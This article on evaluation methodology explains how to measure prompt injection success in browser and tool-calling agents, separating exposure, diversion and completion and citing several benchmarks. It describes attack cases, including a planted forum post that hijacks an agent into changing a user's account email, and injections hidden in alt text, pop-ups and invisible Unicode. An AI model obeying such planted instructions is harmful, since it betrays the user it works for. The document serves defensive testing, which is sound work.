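# Measuring prompt injection success in browser agents that may never reach the injection

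## Why an agent that fails its task can look safe

A browser agent is software in which a large language model operates a web browser for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as booking a table or answering a message, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks and types until it treats the job as finished. The model only takes in text and images and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it pages and turns its output into browser actions. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 40 papers and 68 open-source projects to describe a four-stage workflow that most browser agents follow. The harness interprets the user's request, captures the current page as text or as a screenshot, has the model plan the next step, and executes that step in the browser. It then gives the model the resulting page, and the loop continues.

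The user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model through the same channel. Shaw (2026) points out in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* that an agent has no structural means of telling them apart. An outsider can exploit this with an indirect prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in content that an agent reads while working for its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user's computer, only the ability to post text where an agent is likely to look, such as a forum comment or a bug report. The page element or record that contains the planted instructions is called the injection point.

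A user might ask her agent to comment on a forum post about a broken boiler and say that she had the same problem. On the same forum, a stranger has posted that commenting has moved, and that anyone who wants to comment must first open the account settings and change the email address to one that the stranger controls. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of cases much like this one, run on sandboxed copies of a Reddit-style forum and of the code-hosting site GitLab. In one recorded run, the user only wanted a post upvoted, but the agent, which ran on OpenAI's since superseded GPT-4o, clicked the planted link, typed the attacker's address into the settings form, saved the change and stopped.

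A tester runs the agent on many tasks with planted instructions and counts the runs in which it achieves the attacker's goal. The overall attack success rate (overall ASR) is that count divided by the total number of attacked runs.

An attack can fail even when the agent did nothing to resist it. Suppose the email address on the account is unchanged when the run ends. The agent may have read the stranger's post and ignored it, but it may also have got stuck on the login page, posted the comment without ever opening the stranger's post, or obeyed the post and then failed to find the settings form. Only in the first case did the agent resist the injection, but overall ASR counts all four as failed attacks. Wu and colleagues argue that treating every failed attack as a defence overstates robustness, especially for harnesses that are bad at ordinary tasks. Evtimov and colleagues note the extreme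 case, in which an agent gets perfect security by ignoring its user and stopping at once.

In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model writes the program for a task without seeing any external content, on command-line agents rather than browser agents. Its overall attack success rate (ASR) was 0% against 45 attacks on terminal tasks, but none of those attacks reached its injection point, and the same configuration completed 0% of the user tasks when no injection was present. The 0% ASR is therefore little evidence of resistance, and Wang and colleagues decline to read it as proof that the defence held. By contrast, in Shaw's tests of agents that call tools such as email and databases, an open model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none, which is evidence that it resisted at least those particular injections.

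### The three stages of a successful attack

For the forum stranger's attack to succeed, three things must happen in order. The agent must reach the injection point, here the stranger's post, during the run (exposure). It must start to act on the injection, for example by heading for the account settings, whether or not it finishes (diversion). And the account must end up in the state the attacker wanted, with the new address saved (attacker-goal completion).

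Agents often miss the injection because of ordinary navigation failures. Evtimov and colleagues describe Claude models operating a full desktop on ordinary web tasks with no injections present. The agents spent many of their actions opening the browser, moving the mouse to the address bar and logging in. They then tended to forget which address they were supposed to start from, and explored unrelated parts of the site until their actions ran out. Such an agent is unlikely to reach an injection. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) report the same problem in computer-use agents, which control a desktop as well as a browser. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to navigate to the page that held the injection. They warn that this failure does not imply that an agent would resist the injection if it reached the page.

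A capable agent can also complete its task without seeing the injection. In one WASP task, the agent has to comment "we are working on it" on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue description, which contains the injection.

An attack can also fail after the agent has engaged with the injection. In *ANGLER* (2026), web agents engaged with injected pop-ups 52.4% of the time but had met the malicious objective by the end only 17.1% of the time. Some of that gap may come from agents dropping the attacker's task and returning to the user's, but some comes from agents being unable to complete the attack, which *WASP* calls "security by incompetence".

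The stages fit together arithmetically. Let $N$ be the number of attacked runs, $E$ the number of those with exposure, $D$ the number of exposed runs with diversion, and $S$ the number of diverted runs in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. Then

$$\text{overall ASR} = \frac{S}{N} = \frac{E}{N} \times \frac{D}{E} \times \frac{S}{D}$$

The factors are the exposure rate, the rate of diversion given exposure, and the rate of completion given diversion. Multiplying the last two gives the exposure-conditioned ASR, $S/E$ (successful attacks divided by exposed runs). The intermediate counts cancel, so the equation holds without assuming that the stages are independent. It requires at least one exposed run and one diverted run, because otherwise a later factor divides by zero. For example, CaMeL had no exposed runs on the terminal tasks, so its overall ASR is zero and its exposure-conditioned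 ASR is undefined.

It also needs every success to come from a diverted run, and every diverted run to come from an exposed one. Wu and colleagues included control pages with no injected text, and on these a harness named SeeAct still took the unsafe action in 50.00% of the runs they counted, compared with 49.37% on pages with explicit injections. For instance, an agent may fill in a credit-card field on a course-selection page just because the field is there. That is a security failure, but the injection did not cause it. If a tester counts it as a successful injection, the factors no longer describe the attack.

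Breaking an attack into conditional steps has precedent outside the browser. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, separately reports how often the agent accepts planted content and how often it carries out the harmful action once it has accepted that content.

### How the ranking of two agents can flip

Take two invented agents, each run 1,000 times on the forum task.

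| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exposed runs (share of attacked runs) | 300 (30%) | 900 (90%) |
| Diverted runs (share of exposed runs) | 180 (60%) | 225 (25%) |
| Attacker's goal completed (share of diverted runs) | 90 (50%) | 180 (80%) |
| Overall ASR | 9% | 18% |
| Exposure-conditioned ASR | 30% | 20% |

Overall ASR is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 9% for A and 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 18% for B, which makes A look twice as safe. But among the runs in which the agent reached the stranger's post, the attack succeeded against A 30% of the time and against B 20% of the time. A's overall ASR is lower because A never reached the post in 700 runs. Comparing 30% with 20% still somewhat understates how much more easily A is diverted, because A fails to complete half of the attacks it falls for. Among the runs that reached the post, A was diverted 60% of the time and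 B 25%.

The ranking also reverses in real data. Wang and colleagues tested two defenses on 85 attacks against customer-service agents that call tools (again, not browser agents). One was Meta-SecAlign, a small Llama model fine-tuned to keep user instructions apart from outside data. The other was spotlighting, a prompting technique that marks outside content as data, which they applied to a DeepSeek model. Meta-SecAlign had the lower overall ASR, 11.8% against 20.0%. But it never encountered most of the injections, and it completed only 13.6% of user tasks without an attack, compared with 92.6% for the spotlighted agent. Excluding runs that certainly missed the injection, attacks succeeded in 10 of 28 runs against Meta-SecAlign (35.7%) and 17 of 83 against spotlighting (20.5%).

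These data show that the choice of denominator alone can reverse a ranking. They do not establish that spotlighting is the better defence, because the underlying models differ, each figure comes from a single run of the test, and 28 is a small number.

*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) provides similar evidence from coding agents, in a study of attacks on web software relayed through an agent. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build each carried 38 to 40 of 44 exploits through to their consequences. Execution failures accounted for the small differences between them, and similar failures disrupted legitimate tasks. The study found no gain from an agent selectively rejecting malicious requests. The failures were too few to rank the agents reliably, but they show that an agent can have a lower attack success rate because it is less reliable.

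A less capable agent can still be more resistant to attack. Wu and colleagues compared harnesses after excluding attacks that failed for lack of ability, a distinction that overall ASR alone cannot make. Agent-E showed enough ability on 61.33% of the tasks, against 85.25% for Skyvern 2.0. In the cases left after the exclusion, however, Agent-E avoided the unsafe action 79.76% of the time, against 58.01% for Skyvern 2.0. These figures pool prompt injection with malicious user requests and deceptive page design.

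### Present risk and resistance

Both rankings in the table are correct. Overall ASR estimates how often attacks on this agent succeed, in this setting, now. Someone who runs agent A on that forum today, with that attacker about, should expect to lose the account in about 9% of attacked runs. The reason for the other 91% makes no difference to the user whose email address stays put, and quoting the 30% figure would overstate the present risk more than threefold. (How often real pages carry an injection in the first place is a separate quantity, which a test that attacks every run leaves open.)

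The conditional rates estimate how well the agent resists the injections it meets. They start to matter when the number it meets changes, which can happen without any change to its security. Suppose the developers of agent A fix its login problems, so that it reaches the stranger's post as often as B does. If the other two factors stay the same, its overall ASR rises from 9% to 27%, and A would lose its advantage over B at an exposure rate of only 60%. If the fix also makes A as good as B at completing the actions it starts, its overall ASR is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 43%.

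Changes of this size are realistic. In preliminary experiments for *RedTeamCUA*, GPT-4o often could not find the page with the injection. In the same work, Liao and colleagues later ran Claude 4.5 Opus from the ordinary starting point, where it had to navigate to the injection unaided, and measured an ASR of 83%. The comparison with GPT-4o is loose because the models differ in much more than navigation. Claude 4.6 Opus, which they describe as the strongest model they tested, had a lower ASR of 50%, which they attribute to more advanced defences. A more capable agent is therefore not necessarily easier to exploit, but an agent that scores low because it gets lost will not have such defences to protect it once its navigation improves.

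The upgrade arithmetic for agent A assumed that its diversion rate would hold steady, but it may not. A new model may resist better or worse than the old one. A new harness can change resistance even when the model stays the same. With GPT-4o in both harnesses, Wu and colleagues measured a defence rate of 83.79% in Agent-E and 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. The 300 runs in which A found the post may also differ from the 700 in which it did not. An exposure-conditioned ASR of 30% is a reason to expect trouble from an upgrade, but it is not a forecast of the upgraded agent's score.

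Both kinds of rate also depend on the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives results for seven target agents on 1,024 tasks. The original, fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the injection and try up to 64 times per task, attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against the fixed injections, 0.49%, but its rate rose to 65.23% against the attacker who could revise them. A low diversion rate against a fixed list of injections is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who can watch it and try again.

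## Recording exposure and calculating success among exposed runs

The exposure-conditioned ASR depends on what the tester counts as exposure. In the boiler thread example, an agent could load the first page of comments when the stranger's post claiming that commenting has moved is on the second. The agent could load the right page, but the harness could cut the text off before the post. Or the post could reach the model word for word. A tester could count any of these cases as exposure, and the resulting rates can differ a lot.

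### Three criteria for exposure

The loosest criterion is that the browser loaded the page that carries the injection. A stricter one requires that the injection point itself came back with the page or appeared on screen. The strictest one that a tester can check from logs is that the planted text was in the model's input at some step. (Whether the model gave the text any weight is a further matter, which its later actions may or may not reveal.)

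| Criterion | What the tester logs | Runs it can wrongly count as exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Page loaded | Requests to the web server, or the addresses the browser visited | The post was on another page of comments, or hidden until someone clicks |
| Injection point returned or rendered | The page's underlying structure (the DOM), a screenshot, or the result of a tool call | The harness dropped the text before the model received it |
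| Text in the model's input | The exact text and images sent to the model at each step | The text was in a screenshot but too small to read |

Page loads are the easiest sign of exposure to record. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) computes all its measures from recorded page addresses, the agent's actions and the request logs of its local test sites. It uses these records to detect later events, such as the agent's arrival at the attacker's landing page, but they would also show whether the agent had opened the page with the injection. Server logs alone can miss a page view or suggest one that never happened, because a browser may show a page from its cache without a new request or fetch a page in advance that the agent never opens.

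The tester can check for the injection point by searching the DOM for the planted element and confirming that it is visible. If the test environment supplies the content, the tester can also check at the point of delivery. Wang and colleagues do this for their tool-calling agents. Their wrapper checks every tool result for an anchor, which is a known piece of the original text, and swaps in the injected version the first time the anchor appears. If it never appears, they log the attack as not delivered. That label also covers cases where the anchor appeared but the injected text would have corrupted the record, so it doesn't measure exposure by itself.

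Checking the model's input requires a harness that saves everything it sends to the model. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded such traces for a framework that runs tool-using agents. Each trace contains the model's messages, the tool calls and their results, and labels on the planted content. Their rule-based judge has a separate category for runs in which planted content reached the model but the agent didn't comply even partially. These made up 21.6% of 14,560 runs.

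The 21.6% figure is not the exposure rate, because it leaves out runs in which the agent met the injection. The agent complied fully in another 5.6% of runs and partially in 2.0%, and it must have met the injection in nearly all of those. A further 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal, presumably in many cases after the model had read the planted text. Because mutually exclusive outcome categories split up the exposed runs, it is safer to log exposure for every run in a yes-or-no field separate from the outcome.

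An easy way to record whether a run was exposed is to include a unique marker string in the injection, a word that occurs nowhere else, and search the saved inputs for it. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses a marker while training a web agent inside a simulated web, where a language model predicts each next page. An attacking model proposes an injection and a marker, and it earns credit only if the injection is confirmed to be on the predicted page and a previously successful run now fails.

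An exact match can miss exposures, however. The simulator in that work writes the injection in the style of the current page, and softens or drops requests that a real page author couldn't plausibly make. An agent could therefore read a reworded injection that doesn't contain the marker. A harness that summarises pages before passing them to the model would create the same problem. Finding the marker in the model's input is good evidence of exposure, but a missing marker is only weak evidence that the agent wasn't exposed if anything between the page and the model rewrites text.

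*ANGLER* measures clicks and other signs of engagement with injected content, but these can't replace an exposure log either, because they miss every agent that read the injection and ignored it.

A looser criterion for exposure lowers the measured success rate, because it counts runs in which the injection never reached the model. Agent A from the earlier example completed 90 attacks in 300 exposed runs, a rate of 30%. Suppose that the post reached the model in those 300 runs, but the browser loaded the thread in 450. A tester who counts page loads as exposure would report 20%, making the agent look more resistant.

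### What the harness passes to the model

Two agents can load the same page and receive different text. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of page observation that an agent may receive: the DOM, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is a structured outline of the page that browsers produce for assistive software such as screen readers. The tree has roughly a tenth as much text as the DOM.

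An injection can be present in one representation of a page and missing from another. In the pop-up attacks that Kerboua and colleagues used, the malicious text is invisible to a person looking at the page but present in the accessibility tree. Their banner attacks put instructions in an image's alternative text. An agent that works only from screenshots could open a page containing either attack and never receive the instructions. Words drawn into a picture appear in a screenshot but usually not in the tree.

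For a screenshot-only agent, the tester should save the images sent to the model and look for the injection in them, by eye or with text recognition. A full-page screenshot doesn't show what the agent saw if it views one window at a time, because the injection may be further down than the agent scrolled. For an agent that reads the tree, the tester can search the saved text, provided it was saved after any trimming.

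*BrowseSafe++* controls for these differences when it builds its test pages. It renders each page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a full-page screenshot, and a model checks that the injection survives in all four. If the check fails, it moves the injection elsewhere on the page, and it discards the page after three failed attempts. This stage reduced the number of injected pages from real websites from 48,092 to 33,561, a loss of about 30%. Some of the loss occurred because the stage also requires a clean copy of each page to look harmless in every view. The remaining pages allow a fair comparison of agents that read pages differently, but they exclude injections that are missing from some views, which agents will also encounter on the live web.

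Length limits can also remove an injection before the agent sees it, because some harnesses drop the bottom of a long page. Kerboua and colleagues ran one with a limit of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and it removed 44% of the page text on one benchmark and 38% on another. An injection in the last comment of a long thread could easily be cut this way, even though the server log records the page as loaded.

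Ying and colleagues hid instructions in invisible Unicode characters, which a computer can still read, and found that success depended on how they supplied the content. The attacks never succeeded when they supplied it as plain text, but 116 of 455 runs (25.5%) succeeded when they put it in a file from which the text had to be extracted. A test with plain text alone would have found no weakness, and only a check of the model's input would show whether the hidden instructions were lost before they reached the model or the model ignored them.

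### Two rates from one set of attacks

Wang and colleagues report two rates from the same runs. Let $N$ be the number of attacks, $S$ the number that succeeded, and $U$ the number of runs in which the agent certainly never reached the injection. Then

$$\text{net ASR} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{effective ASR} = \frac{S}{N-U}$$

Net ASR is the same as overall ASR. Effective ASR is close to exposure-conditioned ASR, but it removes only confirmed misses from the denominator, so runs that crashed or whose exposure is unknown still count as failed attacks. With $E$ runs of confirmed exposure and $Q$ of unknown exposure, $N-U = E+Q$, so effective ASR is at most $S/E$ and gives a cautious estimate of how often attacks succeed after contact.

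Their results on AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps such as email and payments, show how much the two can differ. The agents were again tool-calling agents, not browser agents. Each configuration faced the same 48 attacks.

| Configuration | Net ASR | Effective ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24/48 (50.0%) | 24/41 (58.5%) |
| MELON | 17/48 (35.4%) | 17/38 (44.7%) |
| PromptArmor | 17/48 (35.4%) | 17/48 (35.4%) |
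| Meta-SecAlign | 1/48 (2.1%) | 1/4 (25.0%) |
| CaMeL | 0/48 (0.0%) | 0/20 (0.0%) |

Even with no defence, seven runs missed the injection, and removing them raises the rate by 8.5 percentage points.

MELON and PromptArmor tie on net ASR. PromptArmor uses a guard model to find injections in each tool result and deletes the words that the model quotes. MELON repeats each step with the user's task hidden, and stops the run if the agent's real tool calls resemble those from the repeat. Ten of MELON's runs never reached the injection, compared with none of PromptArmor's, so PromptArmor has the lower success rate among exposed runs. MELON's runs may have missed the injection because a false alarm ends the whole run, sometimes before the agent reaches it. The defence itself may therefore have changed which injections the agent met, so success rates among exposed runs may still not be comparable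 between defences.

Meta-SecAlign's result changes the most when success is calculated only among exposed runs. Its net ASR makes it look almost immune, but its agent reached the injection in at most four runs, and one of those attacks succeeded. With no attack present, the model completed only 22.9% of the user tasks. AppWorld injections also tend to come late. The median injection was 40% of the way through a clean run, after the agent had logged in and found content written by other people. Because Meta-SecAlign's underlying model differs from that of the other rows, neither of its rates isolates the effect of the defence.

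"Conditional ASR" can mean more than one thing even within a single study. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 20 of 45 attacks succeeded with no defence, a net ASR of 44.4%. Excluding confirmed misses gives 20/38, or 52.6%. Wang and colleagues' software also computes a diagnostic rate over only the attacks that received a usable verdict, which further excludes crashed runs and failed judgements. With 30 attacks scored, the same 20 successes would give a rate of about 67%.

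For CaMeL on Terminal-Bench, the effective ASR is 0/0, which Wang and colleagues rightly leave undefined instead of entering it as 0%.

### How little four exposed runs can show

Conditioning on exposure removes runs, and a weak agent may have few left. An interval shows how much this matters. For $S$ successes in $n$ exposed runs, with $\hat p = S/n$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

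It is more reliable at small $n$ than the textbook formula $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which would put the lower limit for Meta-SecAlign below zero.

The interval is about 5% to 70% for Meta-SecAlign's 1/4 and about 43% to 72% for the undefended agent's 24/41. From the exposed runs alone, Meta-SecAlign could be far more resistant than the undefended agent or about equally easy to attack. The 25%, from only four exposed runs, is useful mainly as a sign that the 2.1% comes from an agent that rarely encountered the injections. The intervals for MELON (30% to 60%) and PromptArmor (23% to 50%) also overlap heavily, so the difference that broke their tie could easily be due to chance.

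A count of zero needs the same treatment. CaMeL's result of 0 successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%, even if the agent encountered the injection in all 20 runs, which is doubtful.

These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats runs as independent, but some of the AppWorld attacks share a user task, and an agent that gets lost on a task tends to miss every injection placed in it. The intervals also leave out variation between repeats of the whole test, which Wang and colleagues note persists even when the model's randomness is set to zero.

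When agents rarely reach the injection, a tester has to run many attacks to get enough exposed runs. Measuring a success rate of about 25% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 70 exposed runs. Meta-SecAlign reached the injection in at most one run out of twelve, and at that rate a tester would need more than 800 attacked runs to get 70 exposed ones.

### Counting exposure upstream of the defence

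The strictest criterion for exposure, that the text is in the model's input, gives misleading results when the defence works by keeping text away from the model. Suppose an agent reaches an injection in 100 runs. A filter deletes the injection in 90 of them, and the agent obeys it in six of the other ten. The attack success rate is 6% among runs that reached the injection, but 60% among runs in which the text got past the filter. If the same agent without a filter obeys in 50 runs out of 100, the second method would make the filter look harmful, even though it cut the success rate from 50% to 6%. If the filter deleted every injection, the second method would give no rate, because no runs would count as exposed.

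The tester should therefore record exposure before the defence acts. Once the agent has reached the injection, the run stays in the denominator, whatever the defence does next. Wang and colleagues apply this rule when they compute effective ASR. Their software writes the injection into the tool result before any filter acts on it, and they still count the run if the defence then deletes the text or blocks a tool call. This is why all 48 PromptArmor runs count, even though PromptArmor deletes text.

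Exposure is harder to record in CaMeL, which uses one model to write a program and a second to extract values from tool results when the program requests them. Wang and colleagues' wrapper placed the injection in the text of the tool result, but the result could also carry a structured copy of the same data without the injection. The connection to CaMeL sometimes used that copy instead, so the log could show an injection as delivered when no model had received it.

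The rule keeps runs in which the defence stopped the injection, but it shouldn't extend to runs in which the test equipment lost it. One can tell these apart by asking whether a real attacker's text would have disappeared at the same point. Here it probably wouldn't have, because an attacker who edits an email or a product listing changes the underlying record, which is the source of both copies. Wang and colleagues describe a second mode of their software that edits the record itself, but all their reported experiments use the wrapper. Until someone reruns the test by editing the record, 20 is an upper limit on the number of AppWorld runs in which CaMeL met an injection, and its 0/20 is weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

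FocusAgent tests the rule in a real browser harness. At each step, a small language model receives the user's task and the page's accessibility tree with its lines numbered. It picks out the lines that seem relevant, and the main agent receives only those. The method cuts the text by about half, which saves money, and it also tends to discard injections. Kerboua and colleagues attacked it on 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit. The similar-goal attack tells the agent to do a different task that resembles the user's. With GPT-4.1 as the main model, the attack success rates were:

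| Attack | Plain agent | With a security warning | With the warning and trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 32.4% | 32.1% | 0.9% |
| Pop-up | 90.4% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Similar goal | 66.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% |

The middle column matters because the trimmed agent also had a prompt warning it about attacks. The warning alone did little against banners, so most of that drop comes from the trimming. (With Claude 3.7 Sonnet the warning alone brought both the banner and pop-up rates to 0%, which shows that the contribution of trimming depends on the model.)

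A tester who logged only the text that reached the main model would record most of the trimmed runs as unexposed. Kerboua and colleagues found that banner attacks got through when the page held almost nothing else, for example after the agent had opened a broken link or a single image. A success rate computed from the few exposed runs would therefore describe only how the agent behaves on nearly empty pages. The upstream rule counts a run as exposed whenever the agent opened a page with the banner, so the low ASR is attributed to the trimming.

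The trimming deserves only qualified credit for pop-ups. It also removed the close button, which contained the injection too, so the pop-up blocked the page for the whole run. The agent with trimming resisted the attacker's instructions but completed 2.0% of the user tasks, compared with 51.8% with no attack.

Plain truncation and FocusAgent's trimming both remove text before the model receives it, but truncation doesn't select against injections. It cuts long pages at the bottom, so an attacker can defeat it by posting higher up. Counting every run that loaded the page as exposed would therefore credit the agent with resistance that depends on the comment's position. The best solution is to log whether the injection is present both before any text is removed and in the final input to the model. The first count gives the denominator for the whole system. The second shows how much of the system's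 resistance comes from the model and how much from text being removed.

### Overall and conditional rates for research agents

The fullest published example of exposure logging on web content comes from agents that search the web and write reports, rather than agents that operate a browser. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether a short text added to a public page, such as a Reddit thread, could make such agents recommend something that doesn't exist. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), all using the older GPT-4o-mini model. For safety, they posted nothing online. Their software added the planted text, about 13 words, to the search snippet only after an agent's own search returned the target page.

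They call this event return exposure, meaning that the search returned a target page and the agent received its modified content. They saw no report mention the invented product or service without it, so the overall rate splits exactly into two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}]$$

Runs with no recorded exposure also provide a good check on the log. If attacks seem to succeed in these runs, either the log is incomplete or the agent is taking the harmful action for another reason.

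| System and target | Return exposure | Mentions, all runs | Mentions, exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, one page | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM, one page | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink, one page | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink, whole community | 86.4% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

STORM has a higher overall attack success rate than Co-STORM entirely because its wider searches return the poisoned page more often. Among exposed runs, the two systems' success rates are too close to distinguish.

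In the OmniThink rows, exposure rose by 29 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues poisoned a whole community, such as a subreddit, instead of one page. The mention rate among exposed runs fell from 37.8% to 23.1%, so the overall mention rate barely changed. Someone with only the overall figures would conclude that the wider attack made no difference.

In a further test on 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM received the poisoned content 99 times (21.5%) and recommended the invented compound 46 times, which is 10% of all runs and 46.5% of exposed runs. With 99 exposures, the 95% interval for the conditional rate is about 37% to 56%, which is narrow enough to use. Zhang and colleagues print a dash instead of a conditional rate when no question on a topic led to exposure, as happened for weight-loss supplements in all three systems.

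Return exposure is a moderately strict criterion. Another test added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, which the systems then processed as usual. Co-STORM cuts the combined text to 1,000 words per turn of its research, STORM cuts it to 4,000, and OmniThink keeps the three passages that best match each section of the report. Some planted text may therefore never have reached the model that wrote the report. Among exposed runs, the mention rate was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. These rates are fair measures of the systems as built, but they probably understate how often the model goes along with planted text it has read.

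### Estimating exposure from clean runs

Many published tests have no exposure log. Researchers can still estimate the exposure rate by running the agent on the same tasks without the injection and counting how often it reaches the place where the injection would be.

This works because an injection can't influence an agent that hasn't met it. Until first contact, the agent receives the same task and the same pages as it would on a clean site, so its chances of taking each path are also the same. The probability of ever making contact is therefore equal in clean and attacked runs. What the agent does afterwards may change completely, but by then the exposure has already happened. This gives

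$$\text{exposure-conditioned ASR} \approx \frac{\text{overall ASR}}{\text{exposure rate in clean runs}}$$

Suppose a tester knows only that agent A's overall ASR is 9%. She runs the agent 200 times on the clean forum, with a harmless comment where the stranger's post would be, and the agent reaches that comment 60 times. The estimated exposure rate is 30%, so the estimated conditional ASR is 9/30, or 30%. The interval on 60/200 is about 24% to 37%, so the conditional ASR could be about 25% to 37%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 9%.

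The argument holds only if the clean and attacked sites look the same until the agent reaches the injection. If a forum's front page shows the first line of each new post, the agent could meet the injection there, so the front page counts as an injection point. The model, harness, step limit and any active defence also have to match. The injection must also stay in one place. The attacker that Hashmi and colleagues use for evaluation watches the agent's actions and decides at each step whether to inject, so there is no fixed point to look for in a clean run.

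Hashmi and colleagues apply the same idea to each run when they train the attacker. They save clean runs, replay each one up to the chosen step, insert the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker gets no reward if the clean run failed. Since the two versions have the same history up to the injection, the agent's earlier mistakes can't be counted as effects of the attack. However, some randomness in the software that runs the model can still make the continuations differ.

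Clean runs can also show in advance that an injection is out of reach. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) places injections in the first to the fifth tool result of a task. An agent meets an injection in the third result only if it makes at least three calls. In one scenario, the task normally uses a file search, a file reader and a calculator, so the agent reaches the third result in the course of its normal work. In a task that normally takes one call, a failed attack in the third result would be almost no evidence of resistance.

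A tester who uses clean runs to choose the injection point should estimate exposure from several fresh clean runs per task, because the original runs will tend to overstate it. Wang and colleagues took every injection point from a clean run that had reached it, so those runs would suggest an exposure rate of 100%. When they reran the undefended agent with the injections in place, it missed 7 of 48 on AppWorld, 2 of 85 on customer-service tasks and 7 of 45 on Terminal-Bench. The agent had encountered nothing malicious before these misses, so they reflect ordinary variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues chose the pages that came up most often in clean searches, and those pages will tend to come up less often in new runs.

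However, clean runs give only an average. They don't identify which attacked runs were exposed, so a tester can't review those runs to see what the agent did when it encountered the injection, or confirm that every apparent success followed exposure.

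## Checking whether the agent could do the user's task at all

An exposure log doesn't show whether the agent could have carried out the attack. If an agent reads the stranger's post but can't use any of the site's forms, the attack fails even if the agent was ready to obey, and the run looks as if the agent resisted. Testers therefore also measure how well the agent does on the user's task. They do this in three ways, and "conditioning on utility" can mean any of them.

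The agent attempts each of $N$ tasks twice, once on a clean site and once with the injection in place. For task $i$, the variable $C_i$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task in the clean run, $U_i$ is 1 if it completes the user's task in the attacked run, and $A_i$ is 1 if it achieves the attacker's goal in the attacked run. Each is 0 otherwise.

A tester can keep only the tasks that the agent completes on the clean site:

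$$\text{task-conditioned ASR (clean)} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

This estimates how often the attack succeeds on tasks that are within the agent's ability. A tester can instead keep only the attacked runs in which the agent also completed the user's task:

$$\text{task-conditioned ASR (under attack)} = \frac{\sum_i A_i U_i}{\sum_i U_i}$$

This estimates how often a run that gave the user what she asked for also gave the attacker what he wanted. Or a tester can keep every run and report utility next to the attack rate, which involves no conditioning:

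$$\text{clean utility} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{N}, \qquad \text{utility under attack} = \frac{\sum_i U_i}{N}, \qquad \text{overall ASR} = \frac{\sum_i A_i}{N}$$

These describe how useful the agent is with and without an attacker, and how often attacks succeed at present.

A single agent's ASR can vary widely depending on how it is calculated. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks on the clean site. Attacks succeed on 18 of the 100 tasks, including 15 of those 60. In the attacked runs, the agent completes the user's task 45 times, and the attack also succeeds in three of those runs. The overall ASR is 18%. The task-conditioned ASR is 25% (15 of 60) if completion is measured on the clean site and about 7% (3 of 45) if it is measured under attack.

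### Paired tasks in WebTrap Farm

Wu and colleagues built a clean check into WebTrap Farm, the test framework behind their comparison of harnesses. It has 505 attack tasks: 158 prompt injections, 187 deceptive page designs and 160 malicious requests from the user. Each attack task has a paired usability task, which keeps the same interaction but removes the adversarial trigger. If a page tries to trick the agent into downloading a file, the usability task removes the trick and has the user ask openly for the download. If the user asks the agent to post a biased statement on a forum, the usability task asks for a positive statement on the same forum. Scripts in the pages record clicks, form submissions, downloads and permission requests, so the scoring doesn't depend on what each harness logs about itself. (A language model grades the open-ended text.)

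A failed attack counts as a defence only if the agent passes the paired task. Otherwise it counts as a capability failure.

| | Agent passes the paired task | Agent fails the paired task |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | Attack success ($a$) | Attack success ($b$) |
| Attack fails | Defence success ($c$) | Capability failure ($d$) |

The framework leaves capability failures out of its ASR, and separately reports the share of tasks that remain:

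$$\text{ASR} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+c}, \qquad \text{task completion rate} = \frac{a+b+c}{a+b+c+d}$$

A successful attack stays in the count even if the agent fails the paired task. This is reasonable because an agent that has just downloaded the malicious file has shown that it can download files. But the result isn't quite the task-conditioned ASR (clean), which would be $a/(a+c)$. Failing the paired task removes only failed attacks from the count, so the WebTrap Farm figure is always equal to or higher than the task-conditioned one.

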